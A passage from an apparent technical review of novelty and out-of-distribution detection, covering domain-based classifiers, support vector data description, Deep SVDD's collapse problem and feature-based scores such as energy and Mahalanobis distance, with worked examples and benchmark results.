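h = max over i of ( min over l ≠ i of ‖xᵢ − xₗ‖ )

This is the smallest h at which every example lies inside a ball centred on some other example. With the training examples 0, 1 and 2 from the earlier Parzen illustration, h is 1 and the domain is the interval from −1 to 3. An input of 4 is outside it, and there is no separate threshold to choose. This estimate requires discarding duplicates first. If every example had a duplicate, each nearest neighbour would be at distance zero, so h would be zero and the domain would shrink to the examples themselves.

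### Duplicated examples in support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. A kernel function lets it do this in a transformed space, which allows curved boundaries in the original space. If the classes are separable, the SVM applies the worst-case criterion by maximising the smallest value of y(x) f(x) over the training set. In the fruit example above, it puts the boundary at 7, halfway between the apple at 6 and the pear at 8. Copying any example, or adding or removing apples below 6, does not move the boundary. Duin and Pekalska call this hard-margin machine truly domain-based.

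When classes overlap, engineers normally use a soft margin. Each example gets a slack ξ, which measures how far it falls short of its place, and for a linear boundary f(x) = wᵀx + w₀ the machine minimises

‖w‖² + Σ ξ(xᵢ), subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξ(xᵢ) and ξ(xᵢ) ≥ 0.

The sum counts every example, so duplicating one can move the boundary. Suppose there are apples at 0 and 6 and pears at 4 and 10. The formula puts the boundary at 5, which leaves the apple at 6 and the pear at 4 on the wrong side. Adding one copy of the apple at 6 moves the boundary to 8, because the move reduces the total slack of the two apples at 6 by more than it increases the slack of the pear at 4. In another post on 37 Steps, Duin describes this as a probabilistic trade-off somewhere inside a distance-based classifier.

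Duin and Pekalska keep the hard-margin objective even when no boundary separates the classes, so that the method stays domain-based. The resulting negative-margin SVM makes the worst mistake as small as possible. In the example, its boundary is at 5, where the worst mistake is 1, and adding copies of the apple at 6 does not move it. But a single new example can move it considerably. If somebody wrongly records one more apple at 9, the boundary moves to 6.5.

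### Dividing the space without rejecting anything

Ignoring frequencies doesn't help a classifier recognise novelty, and most of these classifiers never reject an input. The nearest centre rule, with centres at 3 and 11, classifies an input of 1,000 as a pear. SVMs, decision trees and the domain version of Fisher's discriminant also divide the whole feature space between the known classes.

Rejection requires a closed description of each class, a boundary that encloses a limited region. The smallest enclosing ball is one such description. For the original fruit, these balls are the intervals from 0 to 6 for apples and from 8 to 14 for pears, and neither contains 1,000. A union of balls is another closed description. The apple at 6 is 4 away from its nearest neighbour, so h is 4 for the apples and their domain extends from −4 to 10. For the pears, h is 3 and the domain extends from 5 to 17.

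These two descriptions give different results for an input of 7.2. It lies outside both enclosing balls, which makes it novel, but inside both unions, which makes it ambiguous. The label can differ too, if the application needs one and assigns it by distance to the domain boundaries. With the enclosing balls, 7.2 is 1.2 from the apples and 0.8 from the pears, so it counts as a pear. It counts as an apple with the unions, because it lies 2.8 deep in the apples' domain and only 2.2 deep in the pears'. The result depends on the shape the designer chose for the domains, and eight examples are too few to show which shape is right.

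A classifier that is forced to answer also can no longer reject unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example of two normal classes, the domains ran from −3 to 3 and from 1 to 7. An input of 20 is 17 away from the first and 13 from the second, so the forced answer is the second class, as it was under Bayes' rule. Unlike the posterior, which was almost 1, the distance of 13 still shows how unfamiliar the input is. For the union of balls, this distance is easy to compute outside the domain, where it is the distance to the nearest example minus h. It is not easy to compute inside the domain, because the balls overlap.

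The 2005 paper treats inputs outside every domain as a problem of class assignment and doesn't develop rejection further. *Growing a multi-class classifier with a reject option* (Tax and Duin, 2008) considers applications that need rejection, such as a face recogniser that must identify a selected group of people and reject all other faces and anything that isn't a face.

### The experiment with banana-shaped classes

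Duin and Pekalska tested five of their classifiers on two artificial, banana-shaped classes in two dimensions that overlapped slightly. They trained the classifiers on up to 50 objects per class and tested them on a fixed set of 200 per class. They repeated this ten times and averaged the worst-case scores.

There is often no formula for the distance from an object to a curved boundary, so they estimated it. They scattered many points around the test objects and had the classifier label them all. For each test object, they found the nearest points with a different label, then repeatedly halved the lines from the object to those points to locate the boundary. They used the distance to the closest crossing as the estimate.

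All the scores were negative, because the classes overlap and every classifier got at least one test object wrong. The decision tree and the negative-margin SVM with a third-order polynomial kernel did very well. The nearest centre classifier and the linear negative-margin SVM were about equal, some way behind those two. The domain version of Fisher's discriminant did badly, which they attribute to its sensitivity to boundary points on all sides of a class. They had also approximated it using the covariance of the data, although they admit that this conflicts with the idea of a domain classifier. The tree's score may be too high, because the tree can give small regions the wrong label and the scattered points can miss those regions.

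The experiment shows that some of these classifiers are workable in two dimensions. It has little bearing on the case for domains, because it compares only domain-based classifiers and includes no unfamiliar inputs to reject and no training sample with misleading frequencies. *Domain Based LDA and QDA* (Tax, Juszczak and colleagues, 2006) later compared domain-based and density-based classifiers under biased sampling.

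### Outliers and hard optimisation problems

A method that relies on extremes is vulnerable to bad data. Adding a faulty measurement of 10 to the examples 0, 1 and 2 raises the largest nearest-neighbour distance from 1 to 8, and the union of balls grows from the interval [−1, 3] to [−8, 18]. A Parzen estimate with a fixed bandwidth would gain only a small bump at 10. Worst-case evaluation has the same weakness. Duin and Pękalska warn that a worst-case score may depend on one unimportant outlier, such as an invalid measurement.

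They therefore require somebody to remove outliers before training. This is awkward, because they also say that only information about the distribution can reveal an outlier, and their approach discards that information. An isolated example may be a mistake, or it may be a genuine object from a part of the domain that the sample barely covers. In the paper on structural inference, Duin and Pękalska answer that an expert who selects the training set can exclude outliers. That works if the expert can recognise a mistake by looking at the object, but it's less practical for a large set that nobody has inspected.

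The other difficulty is computational. Ideally, the boundary of a domain should surround the examples, staying at least a chosen distance from each, without enclosing large empty areas. Duin and Pekalska write this as an optimisation problem, but the distance constraint makes it non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum. They describe such problems as intractable even for simple shapes such as arbitrary ellipsoids, and call for approximate methods.

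In 2006 Pekalska and Duin still described domain-based classifiers as mainly under development. They didn't complete the programme themselves. In *Welcome to 37 Steps* (2026), they write that pattern recognition was an important part of their work until about ten years ago and that both now pursue completely different goals. Fitting a ball around a single class was the part of the problem that was already manageable in 2005. For this they point to support vector data description, which Tax and Duin had developed for one-class classification.

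## How a boundary is fitted around one class

Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the examples of one class in a ball and rejects any input outside it. Tax derives the method in a thesis on one-class classification, and later papers usually cite the account in *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004).

In its strict form, the method finds the centre a and radius R that make R² as small as possible while every example xᵢ satisfies ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R². This is the same ball that gave the class centres in the previous section. One faulty measurement can inflate it, so Tax allows examples to lie outside at a price. With a slack ξᵢ for each example, as in the soft-margin SVM, the problem becomes:

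minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A large C makes it expensive to leave an example outside, while a small C favours a small ball.

To solve this, Tax attaches a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each distance constraint and sets the derivatives of the combined expression to zero. The derivative with respect to R gives Σ αᵢ = 1. The derivative with respect to a gives a = Σ αᵢxᵢ, so the centre is a weighted average of the examples. The derivatives with respect to the slacks cap each weight at C. Substituting these results leaves a problem in the weights alone, known as the dual:

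maximise Σ αᵢ(xᵢ·xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

The expression is the variance of the examples around their weighted average. Maximising it moves the weight to the most extreme examples, as far as the cap allows. Examples inside the ball end up with a weight of zero. Those on the boundary can have a weight between 0 and C, and those outside have a weight of exactly C. The examples with positive weight are the support vectors, and the finished classifier can discard all the others. It accepts a new input z if

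‖z − a‖² = z·z − 2 Σ αᵢ(z·xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) ≤ R²,

where R² is the squared distance from the centre to any support vector with a weight strictly between 0 and C.

### Three examples and a hundred copies

Suppose the class has three examples, (0,0), (4,0) and (2,1), and none may lie outside the ball. The best weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which put the centre at (2,0). The weighted variance is 8 − 4 = 4, so the radius is 2. The first two examples are the support vectors, and the third lies inside the ball. The classifier rejects an input at (2,3), which is 3 from the centre, and accepts one at (2,1.9), which is 1.9 from it. It also accepts (2,−1.9), which is 2.8 from the nearest example, because a ball has to include a lot of empty space to cover a flat class.

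Adding a hundred copies of (2,1) leaves the ball unchanged, because they only repeat a constraint that already holds. But the mean of a fitted Gaussian moves from (2, 0.33) to (2, 0.98), and its standard deviation along the first feature falls from 1.63 to 0.28. The squared Mahalanobis distance of (0,0) rises from 2 to 102. With the usual 95% threshold of 5.99 for two features, the Gaussian would reject both (0,0) and (4,0), which are two of the three distinct objects it was trained on.

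### How slack brings frequencies back

*Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) recommends these methods because they learn an explicit boundary without strong assumptions about the distribution. That is true of the strict ball, but the slack term is a sum over examples, so each copy of a duplicated example is counted separately.

Chang, Lee and Lin show in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that the solution is always the strict ball if C is above 1, and that the radius is zero and the centre is the sample mean if C is below 1/N, where N is the number of examples. Duin and Pekalska set out to avoid this average. Between these values, the method mixes the two. In the three-point example, the ball is strict as long as C is at least 1/2. With C = 0.4, the centre is (2, 0.2) and the radius is 0.8, which leaves (0,0) and (4,0) outside.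 Adding one copy of (4,0) then moves the centre to (2.4, 0) and doubles the radius to 1.6.

Users seldom set C directly. Tax suggests choosing the fraction f of examples that may lie outside the ball and computing C as 1/(Nf). With three examples and f = 10%, C is 3.3 and the ball must contain all three. With the hundred copies of (2,1) added, the same f gives a C of about 0.097. The ball shrinks to a radius of 0.19 around (2, 0.81) and leaves out (0,0) and (4,0), much as the Gaussian did. The smaller ball is reasonable if (2,1) really is that common, but a mistake if the copies are an accident of collection. SVDD is therefore fully domain-based only when C is large enough to rule out slack, and then it has no protection against faulty measurements.

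The ball avoids the intractable optimisation that Duin and Pekalska met with other shapes. Chang and colleagues use a version of SVDD that optimises over R² instead of R, which makes the problem convex. The best centre is then unique, and a solver can't get stuck at a poor local optimum. However, *Towards Convexity in Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes SVDD's non-convexity as unsolved.

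### Curved boundaries

Both the dual and the acceptance test use the examples only through inner products such as xᵢ·xⱼ. Replacing these with a kernel function K(xᵢ,xⱼ) allows curved boundaries, as it does in an SVM. Tax found that polynomial kernels work badly because the examples furthest from the origin dominate the result. The Gaussian kernel, K(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), does better. With it, the classifier accepts z when

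Σ αᵢ exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/s²)

is at least as large as its value at a support vector on the boundary.

In the three-point example with s = 2 and no slack, all three points become support vectors, with weights of about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24, and the threshold is 0.456. The point (2,0), which lies between them, scores 0.466 and passes. The point (2,1.9) scores 0.31, so this version rejects it, although the plain ball accepted it.

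The formula looks like a Parzen estimate, except that the weights come from the optimisation. When s is very small, every distinct example gets the same weight, so the score is a Parzen estimate that counts exact copies as one example. When s is very large, the boundary returns to the plain ball. For values in between, most of the weight goes to examples near the edge of the class.

Tax chooses the kernel width s by counting support vectors. If we remove an example inside the description and refit, nothing changes, and the new description still accepts it. If we remove a support vector, the description usually shrinks and rejects it. The share of support vectors therefore estimates the false rejection rate, so Tax starts with a small s and increases it until that share falls to the desired rate. In a test with 50 examples from a banana-shaped class, the widest kernels left about three support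 vectors, or 6%, and the description rejected about 6% of new members.

This estimate assumes a representative sample. Tax expects it to be far off when the examples cover the right area but occur with the wrong frequencies, which is the situation that motivated class domains. Choosing s this way therefore depends on frequencies even without slack.

### A plane instead of a ball

Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, separate the class from the origin with a plane. Their one-class support vector machine solves:

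minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νN)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·xᵢ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

It accepts z when w·z ≥ ρ. Without a kernel, it accepts everything on one side of the plane, however far away. It also can't handle the three-point example, because one of the points is the origin.

With a Gaussian kernel, K(x,x) = 1 for every input, so all the transformed inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. A plane or a ball can each cut a cap off this sphere. The squared distance from an input to the ball's centre a is 1 + ‖a‖² minus twice their inner product, so a threshold on the distance is also a threshold on the inner product. Tax shows that the plane and ball methods give identical solutions when they use the same s and C = 1/(νN).

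The parameter ν is easier to interpret than C. It is an upper bound on the fraction of training examples outside the boundary and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors. With 1,000 apples and ν = 0.05, at most 50 apples lie outside and at least 50 are support vectors. If ν is below 1/N, no apple may lie outside, and the method ignores copies. If ν is 1, every example must have a weight of exactly 1/N, and the score is an ordinary Parzen estimate that counts every copy. One parameter therefore moves the method all the way from a domain to a density. (The statistical theory of these methods also treats them as estimates of density level sets.)

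### The smallest ellipsoid

A ball extends equally far in every direction, so it suits a class whose features vary by similar amounts. An ellipsoid can be long in one direction and short in another. The minimum-volume enclosing ellipsoid is the set of inputs x with

(x − a)ᵀ M (x − a) ≤ 1,

where a and M give the smallest volume for which every example satisfies the inequality. This resembles a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance, but M comes from the outermost examples instead of the covariance.

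For the three examples, the ellipse has its centre at (2, 1/3) and extends 2.31 to each side and 0.67 up and down. All three examples lie on its edge. Its area is 4.8, compared with 12.6 for the ball, and it rejects (2,1.9). Adding a hundred copies of (2,1) doesn't change it. Changing the units of one feature doesn't affect which objects the ellipse accepts, but it can affect which ones the ball accepts.

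An ellipsoid's extra flexibility requires more data. With ten features, a ball has 11 numbers to determine and an ellipsoid has 65. An outlier can still stretch the ellipsoid, so practical versions again allow some training points to fall outside it. *Ellipsoidal Subspace Support Vector Data Description* (2020), for example, fits the smallest ellipsoid that covers most of the class.

The case for minimising volume assumes, as Tax's density thresholds do, that anomalies are uniformly distributed. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) derives the enclosing ball from the risk of missing such anomalies.

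### Learning the features along with the ball

All these methods need features in which the class forms a compact shape, and raw pixels seldom provide them. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train a neural network φ to produce suitable features. Their method, Deep SVDD, fixes a centre c and adjusts the network's weights W to minimise

(1/N) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2)‖W‖².

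The second term, weight decay, keeps the weights small. The squared distance from φ(z; W) to c then measures how strange a new input z is. A soft-boundary version also has a radius, and penalises only examples that lie farther than this from c.

*Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) points out that classical SVDD penalises only examples outside the ball, while the simpler Deep SVDD objective minimises the average distance of all examples from the centre. Under the simpler objective, adding a hundred copies of one image would make that image about a hundred times as important in training. This form of Deep SVDD keeps the ball from domain-based classification, but its training depends on how often each example appears in the data.

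It also has a trivial solution. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the centre is 2, and the network computes φ(x) = wx + b. Setting w = 0 and b = 2 maps every input exactly to the centre. Apart from weight decay the loss is zero, but an input of 1,000 now looks just as normal as an input of 2. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and identify three ways a network can reach it:

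- If training can move the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero and put the centre at the resulting constant output. They therefore fix the centre beforehand, at the average output of the initial network.
- A bias term such as b can produce the right constant by itself, so they remove all bias terms.
- An activation function with an upper limit, such as a sigmoid, can sit at that limit for every input and act as a bias for the next layer. They use unbounded functions such as the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

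Without b, the small network's best weight is w = 0.86, which gives outputs of 0.86, 1.71 and 2.57. An input of 1,000 gives an output of 857, far from the centre. But these rules prevent only some causes of collapse, because an input feature with the same non-zero value in every training example could still act as a bias.

Tests of the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) treated one class at a time as normal and all the others as anomalies. The figures below for these two datasets are the average AUROC over ten classes. A third test used German stop signs as the normal class, with images altered to fool a classifier as the anomalies.

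| Test | SVDD with Gaussian kernel | Parzen estimate | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.913 | 0.869 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.648 |
| Altered stop signs | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.803 |

Learning the features helped with digits and stop signs but, on average, not with photographs. On birds, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.508, hardly better than guessing. The kernel method had an advantage, since its width was chosen using a small labelled part of the test data. The stop-sign test included only 20 altered images, and an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, reached 0.791 on it.

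### Deep one-class methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Deep SVDD where anomalies are too rare to train on. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) uses it to search for malignant cells on microscope slides. It trains on patches from slides without disease and takes the centre from a network first trained to reconstruct those patches. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists three known problems that remain: the risk of collapse, a centre and radius set by rules of thumb instead of the optimisation, and decisions that are hard to explain.

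Several newer methods change the objective so that collapse no longer minimizes it. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) describe some of them in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*. DROCC generates artificial anomalies close to the normal examples and trains the network to tell the two apart, which is impossible if everything maps to one point. DASVDD requires the features to retain enough information to reconstruct the input.

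Their own solution comes from density estimation. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that transforms data into a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. It calculates the density of an input from where the input lands and how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around it. They consider flows that stretch space by the same factor D everywhere, and prove that fitting such a flow by maximum likelihood means minimising

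the average of ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − ln D.

The first part is the Deep SVDD loss. The second part replaces weight decay and makes the loss infinite if the network collapses, because mapping all inputs to one point would require D = 0. In the small example, D is the absolute value of w, and the best solution has w = 0.87 instead of 0. The corresponding density is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 2/3, the same as those of the examples. This way of preventing collapse therefore turns Deep SVDD into a density-based method.

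Abu Zaid and colleagues put these flows into existing systems for finding defects in manufactured products and report consistent gains over other kinds of flow on two standard benchmarks, MVTec AD and VisA. This comparison doesn't show that the method beats one-class methods in general.

Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo (2026), in *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection*, restore the explicit boundary. In each round of training, their method fits a kernel SVDD to the current features, then adjusts the network to move normal images inwards and anomalies outwards. They report consistent improvements over their baseline and strong results against recent competitors. But the method trains on labelled anomalies, which makes its problem easier than Deep SVDD's.

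Their review of the field also suggests that the shape of the boundary has become less important. Many of the strong methods they describe start from a network trained on a large, general collection of images, adapt its features to the normal class, and then add a simple score based on distance or density. They see the lack of an explicit boundary as a weakness, but still count these methods among the strong baselines.

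### Combining the descriptions of several classes

To build a multi-class classifier from single-class descriptions, we fit a description to each class and check which descriptions accept the input. Suppose a second class has the examples (3,0), (9,0) and (6,1). Its strict ball has centre (6,0) and radius 3, and it overlaps the first class's ball, which has centre (2,0) and radius 2.

- Only the first ball contains (1,0), so the input gets the first label.
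- Neither ball contains (2,3), so the classifier rejects it as novel.
- Both balls contain (3.7,0), so the classifier can reject it as ambiguous.

If the application needs a label for (3.7,0), Duin and Pekalska's rule assigns the second class, because the input lies 0.7 deep in that class's ball and only 0.3 deep in the other. A rule based on distance to the centres would assign the first class, whose centre is 1.7 away, while the second's is 2.3 away. With kernels the choice is even more arbitrary, because each class may have its own s and therefore its own scale of distance. Posterior probabilities don't have this problem, since they put all classes on the same scale.

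The false acceptance rate also grows with the number of classes, because the classifier accepts an unfamiliar input if any one class description accepts it. If each of 1,000 descriptions independently accepts 0.1% of unfamiliar inputs, the whole classifier accepts 63% of them.

Fitting each class separately also tends to make known classes harder to tell apart, as it did for the density estimates of Hechtlinger and colleagues. Tax compared the two approaches on several small datasets, training a description on one class and counting its errors on all classes. On the first class of a sonar dataset, SVDD with a Gaussian kernel had an error rate of 40.3%, while a Parzen classifier trained on both classes had 14.5%. Examples of the other classes can help tighten a description. SVDD requires them to lie outside the ball, again with slack. This reduced the error on one type of glass from 28.6%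 to 11.7%, but slightly increased the error on the sonar class, to 42.8%.

A designer can avoid much of this loss by using the descriptions only as a novelty filter. An ordinary classifier then picks the label from among the classes that accept the input. In the example, the filter would reject (2,3), and the classifier would label only (3.7,0).

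## The case for using a trained network's scores and features

An engineer who already has a trained neural classifier can often add a novelty test without building a second model. The network converts each input x into a list of features h(x), and its last layer turns them into one number per class, called a logit:

f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives one probability per class. A novelty score can use the probabilities, the logits or the features.

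Training a classifier also produces the compact classes that density and domain methods need, because the last layer can separate the classes only if the earlier layers have pulled them apart. Hechtlinger and colleagues relied on this when they fitted densities to the features of Xception. Gao, He and colleagues (2025) note in *TSRE* that scores computed at test time need no retraining, which helps when the training data are private. They also state that density-based detectors generally perform worse than classification-based ones. But they count the Mahalanobis distance on network features as classification-based, so the comparison isn't evidence against densities as such.

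### Four scores

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability that the network assigns to any class. Rejecting inputs for which it is low is Chow's rule, so the score measures ambiguity and is neither a density nor a domain. The score depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit does not change it.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a score that keeps the overall size of the logits:

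E(x) = −log Σ exp f_k(x)

A familiar input should have a low energy. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a maximum softmax probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The negative energies were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the softmax score accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images across six test sets, and the energy score accepted 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets.

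*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) writes the density of the inputs as exp(−E(x))/Z, where E(x) is the energy and Z is the same for every input. Ordinary training doesn't make this equation hold, because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same function of x to every logit changes the energy but not the loss.

For the earlier example of two classes, N(0,1) and N(4,1), network A computes the logits 0 and 4x − 8, and network B computes −x²/2 and −(x − 4)²/2. Both give the correct posterior everywhere. Network A's negative energy is 8 at 4, the centre of a class, and 72 at the novel input 20, so the novel input looks more familiar. Network B's negative energy equals the log of the mixture density up to a constant, and it falls from about 0 at 4 to −128 at 20. The energy score behaves as a density only if training happens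 to produce something like network B.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a density to the features instead. They compute the mean μ_c of each class's features and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, then score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

M(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

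This is the Gaussian model behind linear discriminant analysis, applied to features. The score is density-based, although it leaves out the class frequencies. Any threshold on it accepts a union of equal ellipsoids, one around each class mean. Lee and colleagues justify the model by pointing out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce exactly a softmax posterior. The converse doesn't hold, since other distributions can produce the same posterior, but Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the nearest mean was about as accurate as the softmax.

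In a test of a network trained on CIFAR-10, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the softmax score rejected 32% of images of house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. The full Mahalanobis method rejected 96%, but it also combined scores from several layers and slightly altered each input to raise its score. A later version, Mahalanobis++, rescales every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that this brings the features closer to the Gaussian assumption.

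The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training example in feature space. It makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but the system has to store the features of the training examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the Mahalanobis distance as a way to avoid that storage.

With k = 1, a threshold r accepts every input within distance r of some training example. This region is the union of balls that Duin and Pekalska use as a domain, and extra copies of an example don't change it. With a larger k, the score also depends on how often examples occur. If the training examples are 0, 1 and 2, the third-nearest one to an input of 4 is at distance 4, but adding two more copies of 2 reduces that distance to 2. As k grows, the score therefore becomes less like a domain description and more like a density estimate. Even with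 k = 1, frequencies affect which inputs are accepted if the designer sets r to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

### Confidence far from the training data

The softmax score fails in the region where a novelty test ought to have the easiest job. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider networks whose units are ReLUs. They prove that, for almost any input x, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as we multiply x by a larger and larger number α. The argument has three steps:

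1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active units, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network has finitely many patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, all of them convex.
2. The points αx lie on a ray from the origin. A convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and come back. It must eventually enter one region and stay there.
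3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k for some fixed v_k and a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x leads every other class by a gap that grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same v_k in a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider hard to violate in normal training. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only means that α must be larger. Hein and colleagues contrast this behaviour with that of radial basis function networks, which build their logits from bumps centred on training examples. Far from the data, the bumps fade to zero, so all K classes get a probability of about 1/K.

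Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range, and each of the four networks they tested still gave at least 98.7% of the noise images a confidence above 95%.

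By the same argument, the negative energy far along the ray grows or falls in proportion to α, depending on whether the largest v_k · x is positive or negative, so in some directions the most distant inputs look the most familiar. Gao and colleagues clip each feature to a bounded interval before computing the energy. They do this to remove abnormal activations, but it also limits how large the logits can get. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances grow without limit along the ray, unless the features stop changing, so they reject very distant inputs. Mahalanobis++ loses this advantage because it scales each feature vector to length 1, which bounds the distance.

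Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training networks to give uniform probabilities on noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way accepted no noise images, whereas an ordinary one accepted 82%. The training barely helped with unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. The acceptance rate on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs in 100 other classes, fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%.

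### Features learned for another purpose

A network trained to tell cats from trucks needs only features that differ between the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* bases its objection on this. It describes a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, which classified these images with 95% accuracy. When the network was shown dogs, their features almost coincided with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 at telling dogs from the familiar classes, hardly better than guessing.

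The problem also appears in networks trained for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which need finer features than a network in the extreme case of three classes. The same researchers tested 14 networks on three sets of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The networks accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average when scored by maximum softmax probability, and more than 60% with three other scores based on the outputs, including energy.

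They attribute this to two mistakes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the network rightly assigns them low confidence even though they are familiar. The scores barely distinguished these images from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. In other cases, the network assigns high confidence to an unfamiliar image, such as a close-up of a striped texture. Both mistakes come from using a measure of ambiguity to detect novelty.

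A test on text gave even higher acceptance rates but is harder to interpret. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples is an error only if the aim is to detect covariate shift.

A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score misuses it. To separate these causes, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has access to the unfamiliar ones. The oracle still made errors on held-out images. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes similar to ImageNet's, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data.

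They go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible, because a curved boundary might separate images that a linear classifier can't. Still, the best of six ordinary scores consistently did worse than the oracle.

In another experiment, keeping only the feature directions most useful for a particular unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average. The directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. This suggests that much of the remaining gap arose because the useful information was often in the features, but finding it required examples of the inputs to reject.

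### Training on outliers

If examples of unfamiliar inputs are what detectors lack, we can try supplying some during training. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the loss:

average loss on familiar examples + α × average loss on outliers against uniform probabilities

The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two CIFAR-10 networks, one of which was trained this way with outliers from another collection of photographs. That network was better at detecting new classes but worse at labelling familiar ones that look different, which is the trade-off mentioned earlier. It was no better at detecting handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs.

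That network also lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when pictures of familiar classes came from other collections or had added noise, blur or fog. A penalty for confidence on images that look different can make the network less confident about a picture of a cat in fog. This result comes from one network design and one set of outliers, so the loss may differ elsewhere.

Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

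Combining scores was also unreliable, as was measuring uncertainty about the network's weights. Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together helped some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on the other sets. Uncertainty about the weights shrinks as the network trains on more familiar data, so in the paper's experiment more data made this measure worse at detecting novelty. The paper also finds fundamental limits in deep generative models.

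### Features from large-scale pretraining

The experiment with dogs failed because the network's training never required it to separate dogs from cats. A network trained on a much broader collection has probably learned that difference, and an engineer can use its features without retraining it. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested this with DINOv3, a family of networks trained on unlabelled images.

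Their simpler detector doesn't use class labels either. It fits one mean and one covariance matrix to the features of all the familiar images together and scores new images by Mahalanobis distance. This is a density-based method with a single Gaussian, so it accepts everything inside one ellipsoid. The table gives its AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, SSB-Hard contains classes similar to ImageNet's, and NINCO is a set of difficult unfamiliar images selected by hand.

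| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-Hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

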